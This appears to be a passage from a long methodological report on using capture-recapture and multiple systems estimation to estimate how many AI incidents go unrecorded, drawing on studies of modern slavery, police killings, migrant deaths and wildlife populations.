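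Analysts often keep only the interactions for which they find strong evidence. In *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*, Silverman (2020) found that any reasonable threshold for the New Orleans data removed all the interactions, leaving a model that treats the lists as independent. The lists overlap so little that this result is weak evidence of independence. When Silverman added interactions one at a time in an analysis of six Dutch lists, combining the two smallest lists more than doubled the estimate.

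An empty overlap between two reporters is especially hard to interpret. They may never record the same kind of incident, or they may both record so few that they share none by chance. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (Chan, Silverman and Vincent, 2020) develops methods for fitting models when some lists don't overlap. Even when a model can be fitted, *Bias Correction in Multiple Systems Estimation* (Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker, 2025) warns that small samples can cause substantial bias.

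Dulce Rubio and Kennedy's more limited assumption, about two databases among the incidents that the others missed, also requires fewer overlaps. With five databases, a standard log-linear model requires all 31 observable histories to be possible. Under their assumption, the only histories that matter are those of incidents recorded only in the first of the two databases, only in the second, or only in those two. Because the estimate doesn't use most of the data, these three counts need to be reasonably large.

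### Referrals between sources

Official records of people contain a form of copying called referral, in which one organisation sends people it has recorded to another. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call these people "precaptured" and compare referral to keeping some fish from the first catch and counting them in the second.

Their main example concerns people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10. Three lists, of people in treatment, arrested for drug possession or on probation, contained 192,551 people in all. The courts can put someone on probation after an arrest, and both the police and the probation service refer people to treatment. Four log-linear models reproduced all seven observed counts exactly, but they gave very different totals:

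| Assumption | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 288,000 |
| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 404,000 |
| There is no three-way interaction | 927,000 |

The usual rule selects the last model. Its total would mean that 2.7% of adults aged 15 to 64 used heroin or crack cocaine, which experts considered infeasible. Adding a list of prisoners made the problem worse. The best-fitting of 113 possible models then estimated 1,614,000 users.

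Jones and colleagues then simulated a population of 200,000 to show how referrals cause such errors. The lists were independent except that list 1 referred 20% of its members to list 3, and list 2 referred 30%. The usual model estimated a total of 173,800, with a 95% interval from 170,300 to 177,600.

The error arises because one referral is enough to put a person on list 3. Among people on that list, those on list 1 are therefore less likely to be on list 2. Among people not on list 3, lists 1 and 2 are independent. The odds ratio between lists 1 and 2 thus depends on whether a person is on list 3, which the usual model rules out.

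The analyst can avoid this error by using only people missing from list 3. Of these people, 46,312 were on list 1 only, 6,714 were on list 2 only, and 3,637 were on both. The estimated number missing from all three lists is 46,312 × 6,714 / 3,637, or about 85,500, close to the true 86,595. If AIAAIC and AIM both fed incidents to the AIID but were otherwise independent, an analyst could apply the same calculation to incidents not in the AIID.

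This works only if the analyst knows the direction of the referrals. In another simulation, two pairs of lists were dependent even before any referrals. The four models that fitted perfectly gave totals of 152,600, 181,200, 306,500 and 877,400, and none of their intervals contained the true 200,000. A model written in terms of detection probabilities and a referral rate estimated 199,800. It fitted no better than the other four, so an analyst would have needed to know how the lists worked to choose it.

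Averaging the models would not have helped either, because all four fitted equally well and were wrong. Jones and colleagues advise analysts to choose sources with simple relationships where possible. Otherwise, they suggest recording who referred each person and the date of each entry, so that analysts can remove likely precaptures before fitting a model.

### Removing copied incidents

In the invented example with 300 incidents in A, 200 in B and 60 in both, suppose that B's submission records show it copied 25 of the shared incidents from A. Removing those 25 from B leaves it with 175 incidents, of which 35 are also in A. The estimate becomes:

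300 × 175 / 35 = 1,500

The original estimate was 1,000. The 25 incidents stay in A because A found them itself. The standard error rises from about 97 to about 213 because fewer genuine matches remain.

This correction assumes that B would have missed all 25 incidents if it had not copied them. That is reasonable if B's editors consult A only after finishing their own search. But if AIAAIC submits an incident to the AIID the day after it happens, the AIID's editors might otherwise have found it themselves a week later.

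If B copied incidents regardless of whether it would have found them, the analyst should set the 25 aside completely, estimate the rest, and add the 25 back, which gives 275 × 175 / 35 + 25 = 1,400. The choice between 1,400 and 1,500 depends on how B's editors work, which the capture histories don't record.

The repair also assumes that the analyst has identified every copy and has not mistaken any independent discoveries for copies. If the analyst could identify only 15 of the 25 copies from the records, the estimate would be about 1,230. If the analyst removed all 25 copies and also ten independent discoveries, the estimate would be 1,980. Removing too many matches causes the larger error here because so few are left.

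Entry dates can put an upper bound on how many incidents B copied from A, because B cannot have copied an incident that it recorded first. If B recorded 20 of the 60 shared incidents before A did, at most 40 are copies from A. Removing all 40 from B's records gives an upper estimate of 300 × 160 / 20 = 2,400. The range of 1,000 to 2,400 is too wide to be very informative, and it holds only if A copied nothing from B.

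Even with a perfect list of copied records, removing them would correct only for the copying and would not make the remaining discoveries independent. Both databases may still rely on the same news agency, and B may have stopped monitoring some newspapers because it expects A to cover them.

### The dispute over modern slavery

The most thorough argument about dependent lists concerns the number of people in modern slavery in the United Kingdom. *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) used lists from local authorities, charities, the police, other government bodies and the public to estimate how many potential victims there were in 2013. The government published a range of 10,000 to 13,000 as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

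Their log-linear model excluded interactions among three or more lists. They added two-way interactions one at a time, as long as each improved the fit and was statistically significant. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, reanalysed the same 2,744 recorded cases in other ways:

| Interactions in the model | Estimated total | 95% interval |
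|---|---|---|
| Selected two-way interactions, as in the original | 11,313 | 9,889 to 13,063 |
| All two-way interactions | 11,233 | 6,155 to 20,761 |
| Two-way and three-way interactions, removed one at a time | 5,552 | 4,407 to 7,485 |

One objection is that the original interval is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the researchers had known in advance which interactions to include. Whitehead and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets with two-way interactions similar to those in the British data. Only 39.1% of the nominal 95% intervals from the original method contained the true number of missing victims. When they included every two-way interaction, 94.4% of the intervals did.

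Their more fundamental objection is that nobody has justified leaving out the three-way interactions. The last model in the table has a lower AIC than the original but a higher BIC, so the data don't clearly favour either, yet one model's estimated total is half the other's. In simulations with three-way interactions, the original method's intervals never contained the true number. But the true number in those simulations came from a very poorly determined model, so the simulations show how badly the method can fail, not how wrong the British estimate was.

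The defenders, Vincent, Bales and colleagues, replied in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020). According to the critics' published answer, they argued that a fair simulation would have left out the four two-way interactions that the original study had found insignificant, and warned that the critics' reasoning would "disqualify the entire field of statistical modelling". The critics, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, answered in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020) that a method should work whatever the truth is. An insignificant interaction may still exist and affect the total.

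Silverman makes a stronger case for the method. He accepts that existing versions can be unstable, sometimes dramatically, and that multiple systems estimation (capture-recapture with several lists) is "not a panacea". But he argues that sparse overlaps are inherent in records of hidden crimes, and that governments need some idea of the scale of the problem. He proposes a Bayesian method that treats very large interactions between lists as unlikely and drops interactions with weak support. It gave more stable results on his data sets when he combined small lists.

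That method still excludes three-way interactions. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield also object, in *Discussion of ‘Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery’*, that it understates uncertainty because its results depend on which interactions pass the threshold.

The defenders have made more progress on the width of the intervals. Whitehead and colleagues report that a resampling method from Chan and colleagues raised coverage from 61.4% to 90% in one simulated example. For the British data, it widened the interval to between 9,300 and 14,300. *Bootstrapping multiple systems estimates to account for model selection* (Silverman, Chan and Vincent, 2024) addresses the same problem. By developing these corrections, the defenders have in effect accepted that the original interval was too narrow.

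Binette and Steorts support parts of both cases. They tested estimates on subsets of the records with known totals and called the results "highly encouraging". But they found that a slightly stricter rule for including interactions widened one interval for the British total from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000. They concluded that the narrow interval "appears to be a fluke" and recommended that analysts report results for a range of reasonable settings.

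In March 2020, the UK's Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the original method, citing changes in the data sources and problems with the statistical model. Whitehead and colleagues had also warned that repeated use could undermine the method. Organisations that regularly compared their lists would discover what each had missed and start to collaborate, making the lists less independent. Editors of AI incident databases would be similarly tempted to add any incidents that a comparison showed they had missed.

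The critics' objection to ignoring three-way interactions is even more serious for AI incidents. Five lists gave enough counts to try models with some three-way interactions, although the results were unstable. The AIID, AIM and AIAAIC are only three lists, so a model that allows a three-way interaction needs a different untestable assumption, as with the English drug data.

Whitehead and colleagues suggest tracking the number of recorded victims instead, and allowing for known changes in detection. That count is easy to understand and doesn't rely on a hidden model. For AI incidents, though, a recorded count is a poor substitute for an estimate of the total, because press attention and the databases' methods change quickly, and nobody has measured how those changes affect the share of incidents recorded.

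## How the method has performed on comparable records and known totals

The dispute over modern slavery estimates is hard to settle because nobody knows how many victims there were. Researchers can judge capture-recapture better when they know the population's size or when a fuller record appears later.

### Populations of known size

In 1973, A. D. Carothers published a capture-recapture experiment on Edinburgh's roughly 420 taxis, in which each sighting counted as a capture. Ashbridge and Goudie (2000), in *Coverage-Adjusted Estimators for Mark-Recapture in Heterogeneous Populations*, reanalysed ten of his samples, which contained 500 sightings of 283 different taxis. A model that assumes every taxi is equally likely to be seen estimates a total of 368, with a standard error of about 15. Its 95% interval, roughly 339 to 397, excludes the true total.

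Carothers had more control over his samples than any analyst of AI incidents could. Chao reports that Carothers still could not make the taxis equally detectable, even by choosing new locations at random for each sample.

The same error occurs in two animal populations. One was a group of 135 rabbits in a fenced enclosure, where researchers set traps for 18 nights. The other was a chipmunk population that researchers usually take to be 82. The last column of the table gives Chao's lower bound, calculated with the formula from the section on identifiability.

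| Population | True total | Captured | Equal-detectability estimate | Chao's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis | 420 | 283 | 368 | 395 |
| Rabbits | 135 | 76 | 96 | 131 |
| Chipmunks | 82 | 72 | 73 | 79 |

The equal-detectability model estimates that 85 taxis were missed when the true number was 137, 20 rabbits when it was 59, and one chipmunk when it was ten. Chao's bound is closer to the true number in all three cases and never exceeds it.

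With fewer captures, the results are much less stable. Chao took 14 subsets of the taxi data, each with five samples and between 76 and 187 different taxis. Estimates from the jackknife, then a popular method, averaged 285, and only one of its 14 intervals contained the true total of 420. Chao's estimates averaged 399, and 13 of the 14 intervals contained 420, but some were very wide. In one subset, where observers saw 78 taxis once and only five twice, the estimate was 691, with an interval from 323 to 1,626.

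Part of that accuracy was luck. Chao's original formula leaves out the factor (T − 1) / T, which is close to 1 only when T, the number of samples, is large. Including it would lower the average estimate to about 343. The original "lower bound" exceeded the true total in five of the 14 subsets, because the bound applies to expected counts and the actual counts were small.

Ashbridge and Goudie tried 13 other estimators on the full ten samples and obtained totals from 343 to 504. Their three new estimators gave 427, 429 and 439. An analyst who didn't know the true total would have had little reason to prefer these to the jackknife's 495.

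### A mixture fitted to the taxis

Nobody seems to have published a finite-mixture analysis of the full taxi data, but the two-class model from the earlier section is easy to apply to the counts. The table compares the observed counts with the average counts from three possible populations.

| Times seen in ten samples | Observed | 368 taxis, equally detectable | 202 with detectability 0.05, 242 with 0.165 | 3,800 with detectability 0.001, 303 with 0.1525 |
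|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 134 | 142 | 142 |
| 2 | 81 | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| 3 | 49 | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 or 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Total population | *420* | *368* | *444* | *4,103* |

Both mixtures fit slightly better than the model with equal detectability. The log-likelihoods of the three populations differ by less than 1, but a total must differ by about 1.9 to fall outside a 95% interval. The interval from the two-class model therefore has no upper limit. Ten samples would be enough to identify two classes with unlimited data, but 283 taxis are far too few.

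Other work on mixtures has met the same difficulty. Ashbridge and Goudie note that Norris and Pollock's mixture estimator had very little bias in simulations but usually a very large standard deviation. The University of Kent's *Estimating closed population size from capture-recapture data* offers software for a broader family of mixtures but warns that these mixtures do not resolve the identifiability problem.

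A few hundred AI incidents, most of them captured once, could easily produce the same result.

### Killings by police in the United States

Two federal programmes recorded killings by police officers from 2003 to 2009 and in 2011. The Arrest-Related Deaths programme, run by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, recorded 3,620, and the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Reports recorded 3,385. Of these, 1,681 killings appeared in both. *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (Banks, Couzens and Planty, 2015) used these records to estimate that there were 7,427 killings, 28% of which appeared in neither.

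The two programmes did not share an identifier for victims. Banks, Couzens and colleagues (2015), in *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment*, considered two records a possible match only if they agreed on the police agency, the year and the victim's sex. They then scored candidates by date, age, race and Hispanic origin, chose among plausible matches at random, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. Across the repetitions, the programme's estimated coverage varied by less than two percentage points.

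The small variation across the 1,000 repetitions does not rule out missed matches. Of the Arrest-Related Deaths records that remained unmatched, 82% had no candidate because no FBI record shared their agency, year and sex. A wrong agency code would hide a true match in every repetition. Random matching of AI incidents would have the same weakness if the analyst first required records to share a country or month.

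The estimate of 7,427 also assumes that police agencies absent from both records had killed nobody. For an upper figure, the researchers used capture-recapture to estimate the number of missing agencies, and assumed that these had as many killings on average as the observed ones. This raised the total to 9,937, with 46% of killings unrecorded. That total is probably too high, because the missing agencies are more likely to resemble those in only one record, which averaged 1.5 killings, than those in both, which averaged 5.2. The same problem arises for AI incidents when a country or company has no entries in any database.

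The assessment did separate better detection from a real rise in killings, which a raw count could not do. Staff began searching the web for cases in 2009, and the Arrest-Related Deaths programme recorded 689 killings in 2011, 70% more than the average of 406 a year from 2003 to 2008. But the estimated true number for 2011 was about 1,000, only 8% above the average estimate for all eight years, so most of the recorded increase came from better detection. AI incident databases need to make the same distinction whenever they adopt new search tools.

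### Borrowing an odds ratio from other countries

The researchers could not measure dependence between the lists because they had only two. The technical assessment argued that a report to one programme might raise or lower the chance of a report to the other, and assumed that these effects would largely cancel out.

In *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, Lum and Ball (2015) thought positive dependence between the two lists more plausible. Coordinators in 26 states had relied entirely on the media to find cases for the Arrest-Related Deaths programme, and killings prominent enough for press coverage were probably also more likely to be reported to the FBI.

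They therefore borrowed odds ratios from records of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had three to five lists:

1. Divide each country's data by region and period, and fit a log-linear model with all two-way interactions to each part.
2. Calculate the odds ratio between every pair of lists, including the estimated missing deaths.
3. Apply each of these odds ratios to the American counts and calculate a new total.

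Most pairs of lists had positive dependence, from 68% of pairs in Syria to 93% in Kosovo. The typical adjusted total for the United States was about 10,000 killings, which raises the unrecorded share from 28% to 47%. With 1,939 killings in one record only, 1,704 in the other only and 1,681 in both, the formula from the previous section gives the number missing as θ × 1,939 × 1,704 / 1,681, or about 1,966 × θ, where θ is the odds ratio. A total of 10,000 therefore requires an odds ratio of about 2.4.

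The adjustment assumes that the dependence between two American record systems resembles that between lists from five countries, compiled largely during armed conflicts. It also relies on the untestable assumptions of the log-linear models used for those countries. Lum and Ball found similar distributions of odds ratios in all five, which gives the first assumption some support. Colombia is an especially useful comparison because its lists include one from the police and one from media and non-governmental reports.

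Analysts of AI incidents have no such collection of odds ratios for comparable databases. They could use values from human rights data, but two databases that both draw on news articles might be far more dependent than a police register and a charity's list.

Later data allow a rough check on the American estimates. Pacific Standard's *How Many People Are Really Killed by Police in the United States?* describes a study of police killings in 2015 that compared death certificates with The Counted, a list compiled from news reports. The Counted had 1,086 deaths, the certificates identified 523, and 487 were in both. The estimated total was at least 1,166, and The Counted had found about 93% of that total.

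The original estimate of 7,427 averages 928 a year, well below the number that The Counted recorded in 2015. The upper estimate averages 1,242 a year and Lum and Ball's averages about 1,250, both much closer to the 2015 estimate. This suggests that the original estimate was too low, although the number of killings may have changed between the two periods.

The check doesn't confirm the correction for killings by agencies that reported nothing or the correction for dependence among those that reported. Lum and Ball suggest that missing agencies could raise their total by another 30%, to about 1,625 a year, far above the 2015 estimate. The 2015 estimate also relies on the assumption that news reports and death certificates are independent.

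### From conflict events to deaths at sea

Unlike police records, which list individual victims, AI incident databases list events. The Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* outlines a 2015 proposal by Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan to use mark and recapture to estimate the true number of conflict events, including unreported ones. Because news coverage of conflict depends on an event's location, type and severity, two news sources are likely to miss many of the same events. The proposal is a precedent for estimating the number of events from news reports, but the true number of conflict events is rarely known, so the estimates can rarely be checked against it.

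The closest comparison with AI incidents is Zens and Sigman's study of migrant deaths in the central Mediterranean. They used the Missing Migrants Project, a database in which the International Organization for Migration records deadly incidents and the sources that reported them. They excluded entries that covered several incidents over a long period and merged entries that belonged to the same event. That left 1,562 incidents and 25,712 people dead or missing between February 2014 and December 2025.

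They then classified every source as an international organisation, a government, a non-governmental organisation or media. An incident attributed to "IOM Libya, Lana News", for example, counted as a capture by an international organisation and by the media. International organisations captured 72% of the recorded incidents, media 30%, non-governmental organisations 17% and governments 11%. Only 423 incidents had sources of more than one type.

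Grouping sources into broad types suits a database whose team compiles other observers' reports. The project's team may not record every newspaper that covered a shipwreck, but it is more likely to record at least one. An analyst of the AI Incident Database could group outlets in the same way.

The way the team collects reports still affects the data. Until 2017 it relied mainly on media and on reports from the organisation's Italian office, and later it added staff and reports from Libya. Media were the strongest source in 2014 and 2015, but international organisations were stronger later, partly because of these changes.

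### How severity affects the estimate

Zens and Sigman fitted a latent-class model in which each class has its own probability of detection by each type of reporter and its own distribution of deaths per incident. They divided each year into two seasons and kept the classes the same throughout the study, but let their shares change from season to season. Keeping the classes fixed lets the model use data from other seasons when a season has few incidents. The drawback is that the model has to represent any improvement in reporting as a change in the mix of incidents.

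The model uses the number of deaths to help determine an incident's probable class. It then estimates how many incidents in each class no reporter recorded, and draws a death count for each missing incident from that class's distribution. Most of these incidents belong to classes that are hard to detect, which tend to have fewer deaths.

Suppose 1,000 incidents fall into two classes. The 300 severe incidents average 40 deaths, and reporters miss 10% of them. The 700 smaller incidents average five deaths, and reporters miss half. Reporters then miss 380 incidents, which caused 2,950 deaths. The recorded incidents average about 20 deaths, so multiplying that average by 380 would give about 7,700 missing deaths, more than two and a half times the correct number. An estimate of people harmed by AI would have the same error if the analyst assumed that missing incidents were as serious as recorded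 ones.

For the Mediterranean, the median estimates were 2,482 incidents (95% interval 2,170 to 2,952) and 35,521 deaths (31,922 to 41,413). The records therefore include 53% to 72% of incidents but 62% to 81% of deaths. The medians imply about 11 deaths per missing incident, compared with 16.5 per recorded one. The estimated chance that an incident was recorded rose from slightly above 60% for incidents with few deaths to about 75% for larger ones.

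The chance that an incident was detected stayed fairly stable over the years, but perhaps only because two trends offset each other. Large incidents seem to have become easier to detect, while the average incident became smaller and therefore harder to detect. The share of AI incidents that get recorded could likewise stay stable while detection of serious cases improves and the number of minor ones grows.

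### Other codings and other models

Zens and Sigman chose the four reporter types partly by judgement, so they also tried two alternatives. The three-list version combined international and non-governmental organisations, which removed the overlap between them and reduced the number of incidents with more than one type of source from 423 to 314. The five-list version split governments into European and non-European, which left some capture histories with only one or two incidents.

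Most of the resulting estimates stayed within or close to the original intervals, which is evidence that the coding did not determine the result. The main exception was the five-list estimate of deaths with separate seasons, which ranged from 34,060 to 45,075 and depended on a few overlapping records. The comparison can't reveal errors in the database, because all three versions use the same incidents and sources.

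Changes to the model had a larger effect on the uncertainty. The March 2026 version of the paper used the same 1,562 incidents, but with yearly instead of seasonal shares and a different distribution for deaths, and its interval ran from 2,200 to 2,591. The September version changed both, among other things, and its interval was twice as wide.

The researchers also tried 243 combinations of priors, and most of the median estimates fell within the original interval. However, no prior made nearly invisible incidents likely. Even the prior that most favoured low detectability gave a class only about a 2% chance of having a detectability below 0.01 for a given reporter. The deaths help distinguish classes among the recorded incidents, but they can't show how many incidents belong to a class that reporters almost never capture.

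The method performed well in simulations with a true total of 2,500 incidents and four reporters. In three settings, the average error in the estimated number of missing incidents was under 3%, and between 93.5% and 96.5% of the 95% intervals contained the true number. In all three, reporters were independent within a class, as the model assumes. Each reporter also had at least a 15% chance of capturing any given incident in the least detectable class, so together they found about half of that class. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the method performs when reporters copy each other or when some incidents are almost impossible to detect.

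In the simulations, Chao's formula also overestimated the number of missing incidents when lists differed greatly in thoroughness. With four independent reporters that captured 40%, 10%, 12% and 20% of incidents, the overestimate averaged 67%. Including the factor (T − 1) / T would still leave an overestimate of about 24%. The formula may therefore not give a lower bound for AI databases of very different sizes, even if none copies another.

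### Comparison with an earlier estimate of migrant deaths

Farcomeni (2022), in *How many refugees and migrants died trying to reach Europe?*, estimated that about 40,000 people died in about 5,500 attempts to enter the European Union between January 1993 and March 2019, and that the media missed about 20% of the deadly attempts and slightly less than 10% of the deaths. Both shares are much larger for the central Mediterranean.

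Zens and Sigman identify three weaknesses in the earlier method. It treats sources as independent, although the media often repeat official reports. It doesn't readily share information between years, and it relies on one selected regression model. Their model allows for dependence between sources that arises from differences between incidents, shares classes across years, and averages over the number of classes.

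These improvements may explain only part of the difference in results. Farcomeni's data cover all EU borders, including land crossings, and begin in a quieter period. When Zens and Sigman applied a simple regression without list interactions to their own data, its estimates fell within or near their mixture model's intervals, usually towards the lower end. The two methods' estimates therefore differ less on the same incidents than the published figures do.

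As with other latent-class models, copying within a class would still make the newer estimate too low. The project's team may also leave out some sources once it has documented an incident. Zens and Sigman suggest that this would also make their estimate of missing incidents too low, but lost overlap usually makes an estimate too high, as in the earlier example of editors who omitted half of the second articles. The newer estimate could therefore be too low or too high overall.

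### Size, stability and outside confirmation

The table compares the studies that have enough published detail to judge all three points.

| Population | Estimated share missed | Effect of changing the model | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh taxis | 23% with equal detectability | Totals from 343 to 504 across 14 estimators, and no upper limit with a two-class mixture | Known total, of which observers missed 33% |
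| US police killings | 28% | 46% with missing agencies, 47% with dependence between lists | A later news-based list suggests the first estimate was too low |
| Central Mediterranean incidents | 28% to 47% | Similar totals with other codings, but an interval twice as wide after changes to the model | None |

Where outside evidence exists, it suggests that the simplest estimates were too low. Unequal detectability and positive dependence would bias estimates in this direction, and both are likely among AI incident databases. Avoidance, missed matches and lost overlap could still make an estimate of AI incidents too high.

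The recorded shares can't be used to scale up counts of AI incidents. Everyone counted in the police and migrant records was dead or missing, and deaths and disappearances are easier to define than most harms from AI and more likely to attract attention. Even so, reporters missed more than a third of the smallest deadly incidents at sea, according to the mixture model. An unfair loan decision or a false entry in a medical file would probably be much harder to detect.

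All of these studies also used closed-population models. Zens and Sigman allowed the mix of incidents to change over time, but their capture histories show which types of reporter recorded an incident, not when. Their results therefore do not test the entry and retention probabilities that a Jolly-Seber model would estimate for AI incidents.

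## Carrying out and checking an estimate for AI incidents

It is safer to settle each choice in a fixed order before calculating anything, because an analyst who knows the estimated total may be tempted to adjust the matching rule or the model until the total looks reasonable. The table lists nine steps and the main error each helps to prevent.

| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix one narrow, countable question | Comparing databases that count different things |
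| 2. Save a dated copy of every database | Entries that change during the analysis, so that nobody can repeat it |
| 3. Match records within and between databases | Missed matches, which raise the estimate, and false ones, which lower it |
| 4. Remove known referrals | Mistaking copied incidents for independent discoveries |
| 5. Divide incidents by type of harm and severity | Unequal detectability |
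| 6. Fit a set of models stated in advance | Choosing a model because its total is convenient |
| 7. Test how well each model fits | Relying on a model that can't reproduce the observed histories |
| 8. Simulate data with a known total | Biased estimates, overly narrow intervals and programming mistakes |
| 9. Publish the range across models beside a lower bound | False precision |

### Asking a countable question

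For the first step, Mengesha and colleagues provide a template called SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe). The question takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For example, an analyst might ask, "Among people in the United States whom the police investigated using face recognition, how many did the police wrongly arrest per calendar year?"

This wording counts each arrest as one incident, so a lawsuit by three wrongly arrested people counts as three incidents, and an article about how unreliable face recognition is in general counts as none. The opportunity part also identifies the group whose size the analyst would need to turn a total into a rate.

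A narrow question makes the incidents more alike, but fewer of them will appear in more than one database. In the invented example with 60 shared incidents, the standard error is about 10% of the estimated total. If the question covered only a tenth of those incidents, the databases would share six and the standard error would be about 31% of the estimated total. Dividing incidents by severity in the fifth step also leaves fewer shared incidents in each group, so the data may support only two or three broad groups.

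Mengesha and colleagues also count partial matches, which are incidents that fit some parts of the question but not others. They suggest making the question less specific if partial matches greatly outnumber full matches. The analyst should make this change before estimating a total.

### Testing the models

The analyst should fit models with different identifying assumptions, because models that share an assumption can agree and all be wrong. For three databases observed over several quarters, the set might include a log-linear model with all two-way interactions, a closed mixture, and Jolly-Seber models with one and two classes. The analyst should write down what each model assumes about the missing incidents. If incidents arrived in batches, the analyst should resample whole batches to calculate the intervals.

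One useful way to test the method is to treat a single database as a population of known size. In the earlier example of copying, database A holds 300 incidents, including 100 that B also holds, 75 that C also holds and 25 that B and C both hold. Estimating the size of A from the overlap between B and C within it gives 100 × 75 / 25 = 300, which is correct.

The same test missed the copying in the first example, but it detects unequal detectability in the population of 200 conspicuous and 800 obscure incidents. With three equally thorough and independent reporters, A would hold 140 incidents on average. B and C would each hold about 52 of those, and about 25 would be in both. The estimated size of A is then only about 108, well below the actual 140.

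In the simulation step, the analyst treats one fitted model as the truth, generates perhaps 200 artificial data sets from it, and fits every candidate model to each of them. If a method's 95% intervals work properly, about 190 of the 200 will contain the known total, give or take six. The analyst then repeats this with each of the other models as the truth, and again with plausible rates of copying and missed matches. The simulations measure how wrong each estimate would be if a different model were correct, but they can't identify the correct model.

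### Publishing a range

For the invented population observed over five occasions, an analyst would publish the one-class total of 439 and the two-class total of 1,000, with their intervals, alongside Chao's lower bound of 564. The one-class total is below that bound, which is a good reason to distrust the one-class model. The analyst should also publish the number of incidents with each capture history, so that others can fit models the analyst didn't consider.

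Sometimes it is better not to publish a total. Mengesha and colleagues recommend abstaining when experts' plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. A similar limit, chosen in advance, would also suit the range of estimates from different models. The lower bound could be worth publishing even without a total.

### What the software can fit

Three free programs cover most of the models in this procedure. *openCR* is a package for the statistical language R, and *openCR 2.2* documents its models. Wildlife researchers commonly use MARK, a Windows program described in Colorado State University's *Program MARK*. LCMCR, another R package, carries out Manrique-Vallier's Bayesian latent-class method.

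| Program | Can fit | Can't fit |
|---|---|---|
| openCR | Jolly-Seber models with a super-population, the robust design, and mixtures of two or three classes | Separate sets of classes for detectability and retention |
| MARK | Jolly-Seber, closed and robust-design models, including mixtures and temporary emigration | Measured traits of each incident in models that estimate N directly |
| LCMCR | Closed models in which every reporter has its own detectability in each class | Entry, retention or the order of captures |

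MARK can't use an incident's severity to predict its chance of capture in a model that includes N, because nobody knows the severity of the incidents that were never captured. Both MARK and openCR can instead model only the captured incidents and then calculate N from their estimated chances of capture. Dividing the data into severity groups is simpler and works in all three programs.

MARK also estimates how many of a model's unknowns the data can determine, which helps to find problems such as being unable to separate retention from detectability in the last quarter. This estimate would not have revealed the problem with Link's two populations, because the model for each is identifiable on its own.

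None of these programs is designed to model one particular database copying from another. Log-linear models can include such links, and an analyst can fit these models with ordinary Poisson regression software.

### Why a total is not a level of risk

The estimated number of AI incidents can rise even as the number of incidents per use falls. If the estimate rose from 1,000 last year to 1,500 this year, but people used the systems three times as much, the number of incidents per use would have halved. Calculating this rate requires a measure of exposure, the amount of use that could lead to harm, and capture histories contain no information about it.

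To estimate exposure for their question about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues started with OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combined this with the number of US users of all chatbots and OpenAI's data on how often its models responded badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
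| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Database entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of harmful responses rose by about two thirds, while the share of conversations with a harmful response fell by almost half. These figures are rough, mainly because the researchers assumed that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave a weight of 59% to use having grown while harm per conversation fell, and 10% to both having grown. The remaining 32% was for changes too small to classify.

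Capture-recapture could not have estimated the 4 million conversations from the 12 entries. Any overlap with another news-based database would come almost entirely from cases that led to a death or a lawsuit, so the estimate would cover those cases and miss nearly all the others.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to measure exposure for generative AI as a whole. They built an incident index from recorded incidents, lawsuits and companies' moderation figures, and a usage index from users, messages, computing and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350%, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by 80%.

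The fall in the ratio suggests that the systems became more reliable, but the ratio would also fall if a smaller share of incidents were recorded. A drop in that share from 50% to 10% would explain the whole change. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting did increase. A capture-recapture estimate for each year would help to test this, although it would have the same trouble with nearly invisible incidents as any such estimate.

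Capture-recapture suits separate, serious events that several kinds of observer could discover, such as wrongful arrests. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from platforms, rather than incident counts, when a harm is very common, such as non-consensual sexual deepfakes, or too private and diffuse for people to report. Attacks are also hard to count because attackers conceal their attempts and failed ones often go unreported. Where an authoritative register already exists, as with some vehicle crashes, an analyst should start with it.

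### An audit that is independent by design

All the models above make an untestable assumption about how reporters are related. Auditing a random sample can remove the need for that assumption for incidents within a known set of records. Robert Lyles and colleagues call such a sample an anchor stream. The auditors draw it at random after the existing databases have collected their incidents, so an incident's presence in a database doesn't affect its chance of selection.

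*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from the Georgia Cancer Registry. Hospitals had been reporting possible recurrences of breast cancer since 2013, but the reports were incomplete and sometimes wrong. The researchers drew a random sample of 200 patients, and trained staff reviewed their medical records to find out whose cancer had recurred.

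An AI regulator could do the same with complaints. Suppose it has received 50,000, each about a different event, and auditors investigate 500 chosen at random. They find 20 AI incidents, of which five are already in a public database. The estimated number of incidents among all the complaints is 50,000 × 20 / 500 = 2,000, and the database covers an estimated 5 / 20 = 25% of them.

The exact 95% interval for coverage is wide, roughly 9% to 49%, because it is based on only 20 incidents. The interval for the total is about 1,200 to 3,100. If an audit of 2,000 complaints found incidents at the same rates, the interval for coverage would narrow to 16% to 36%.

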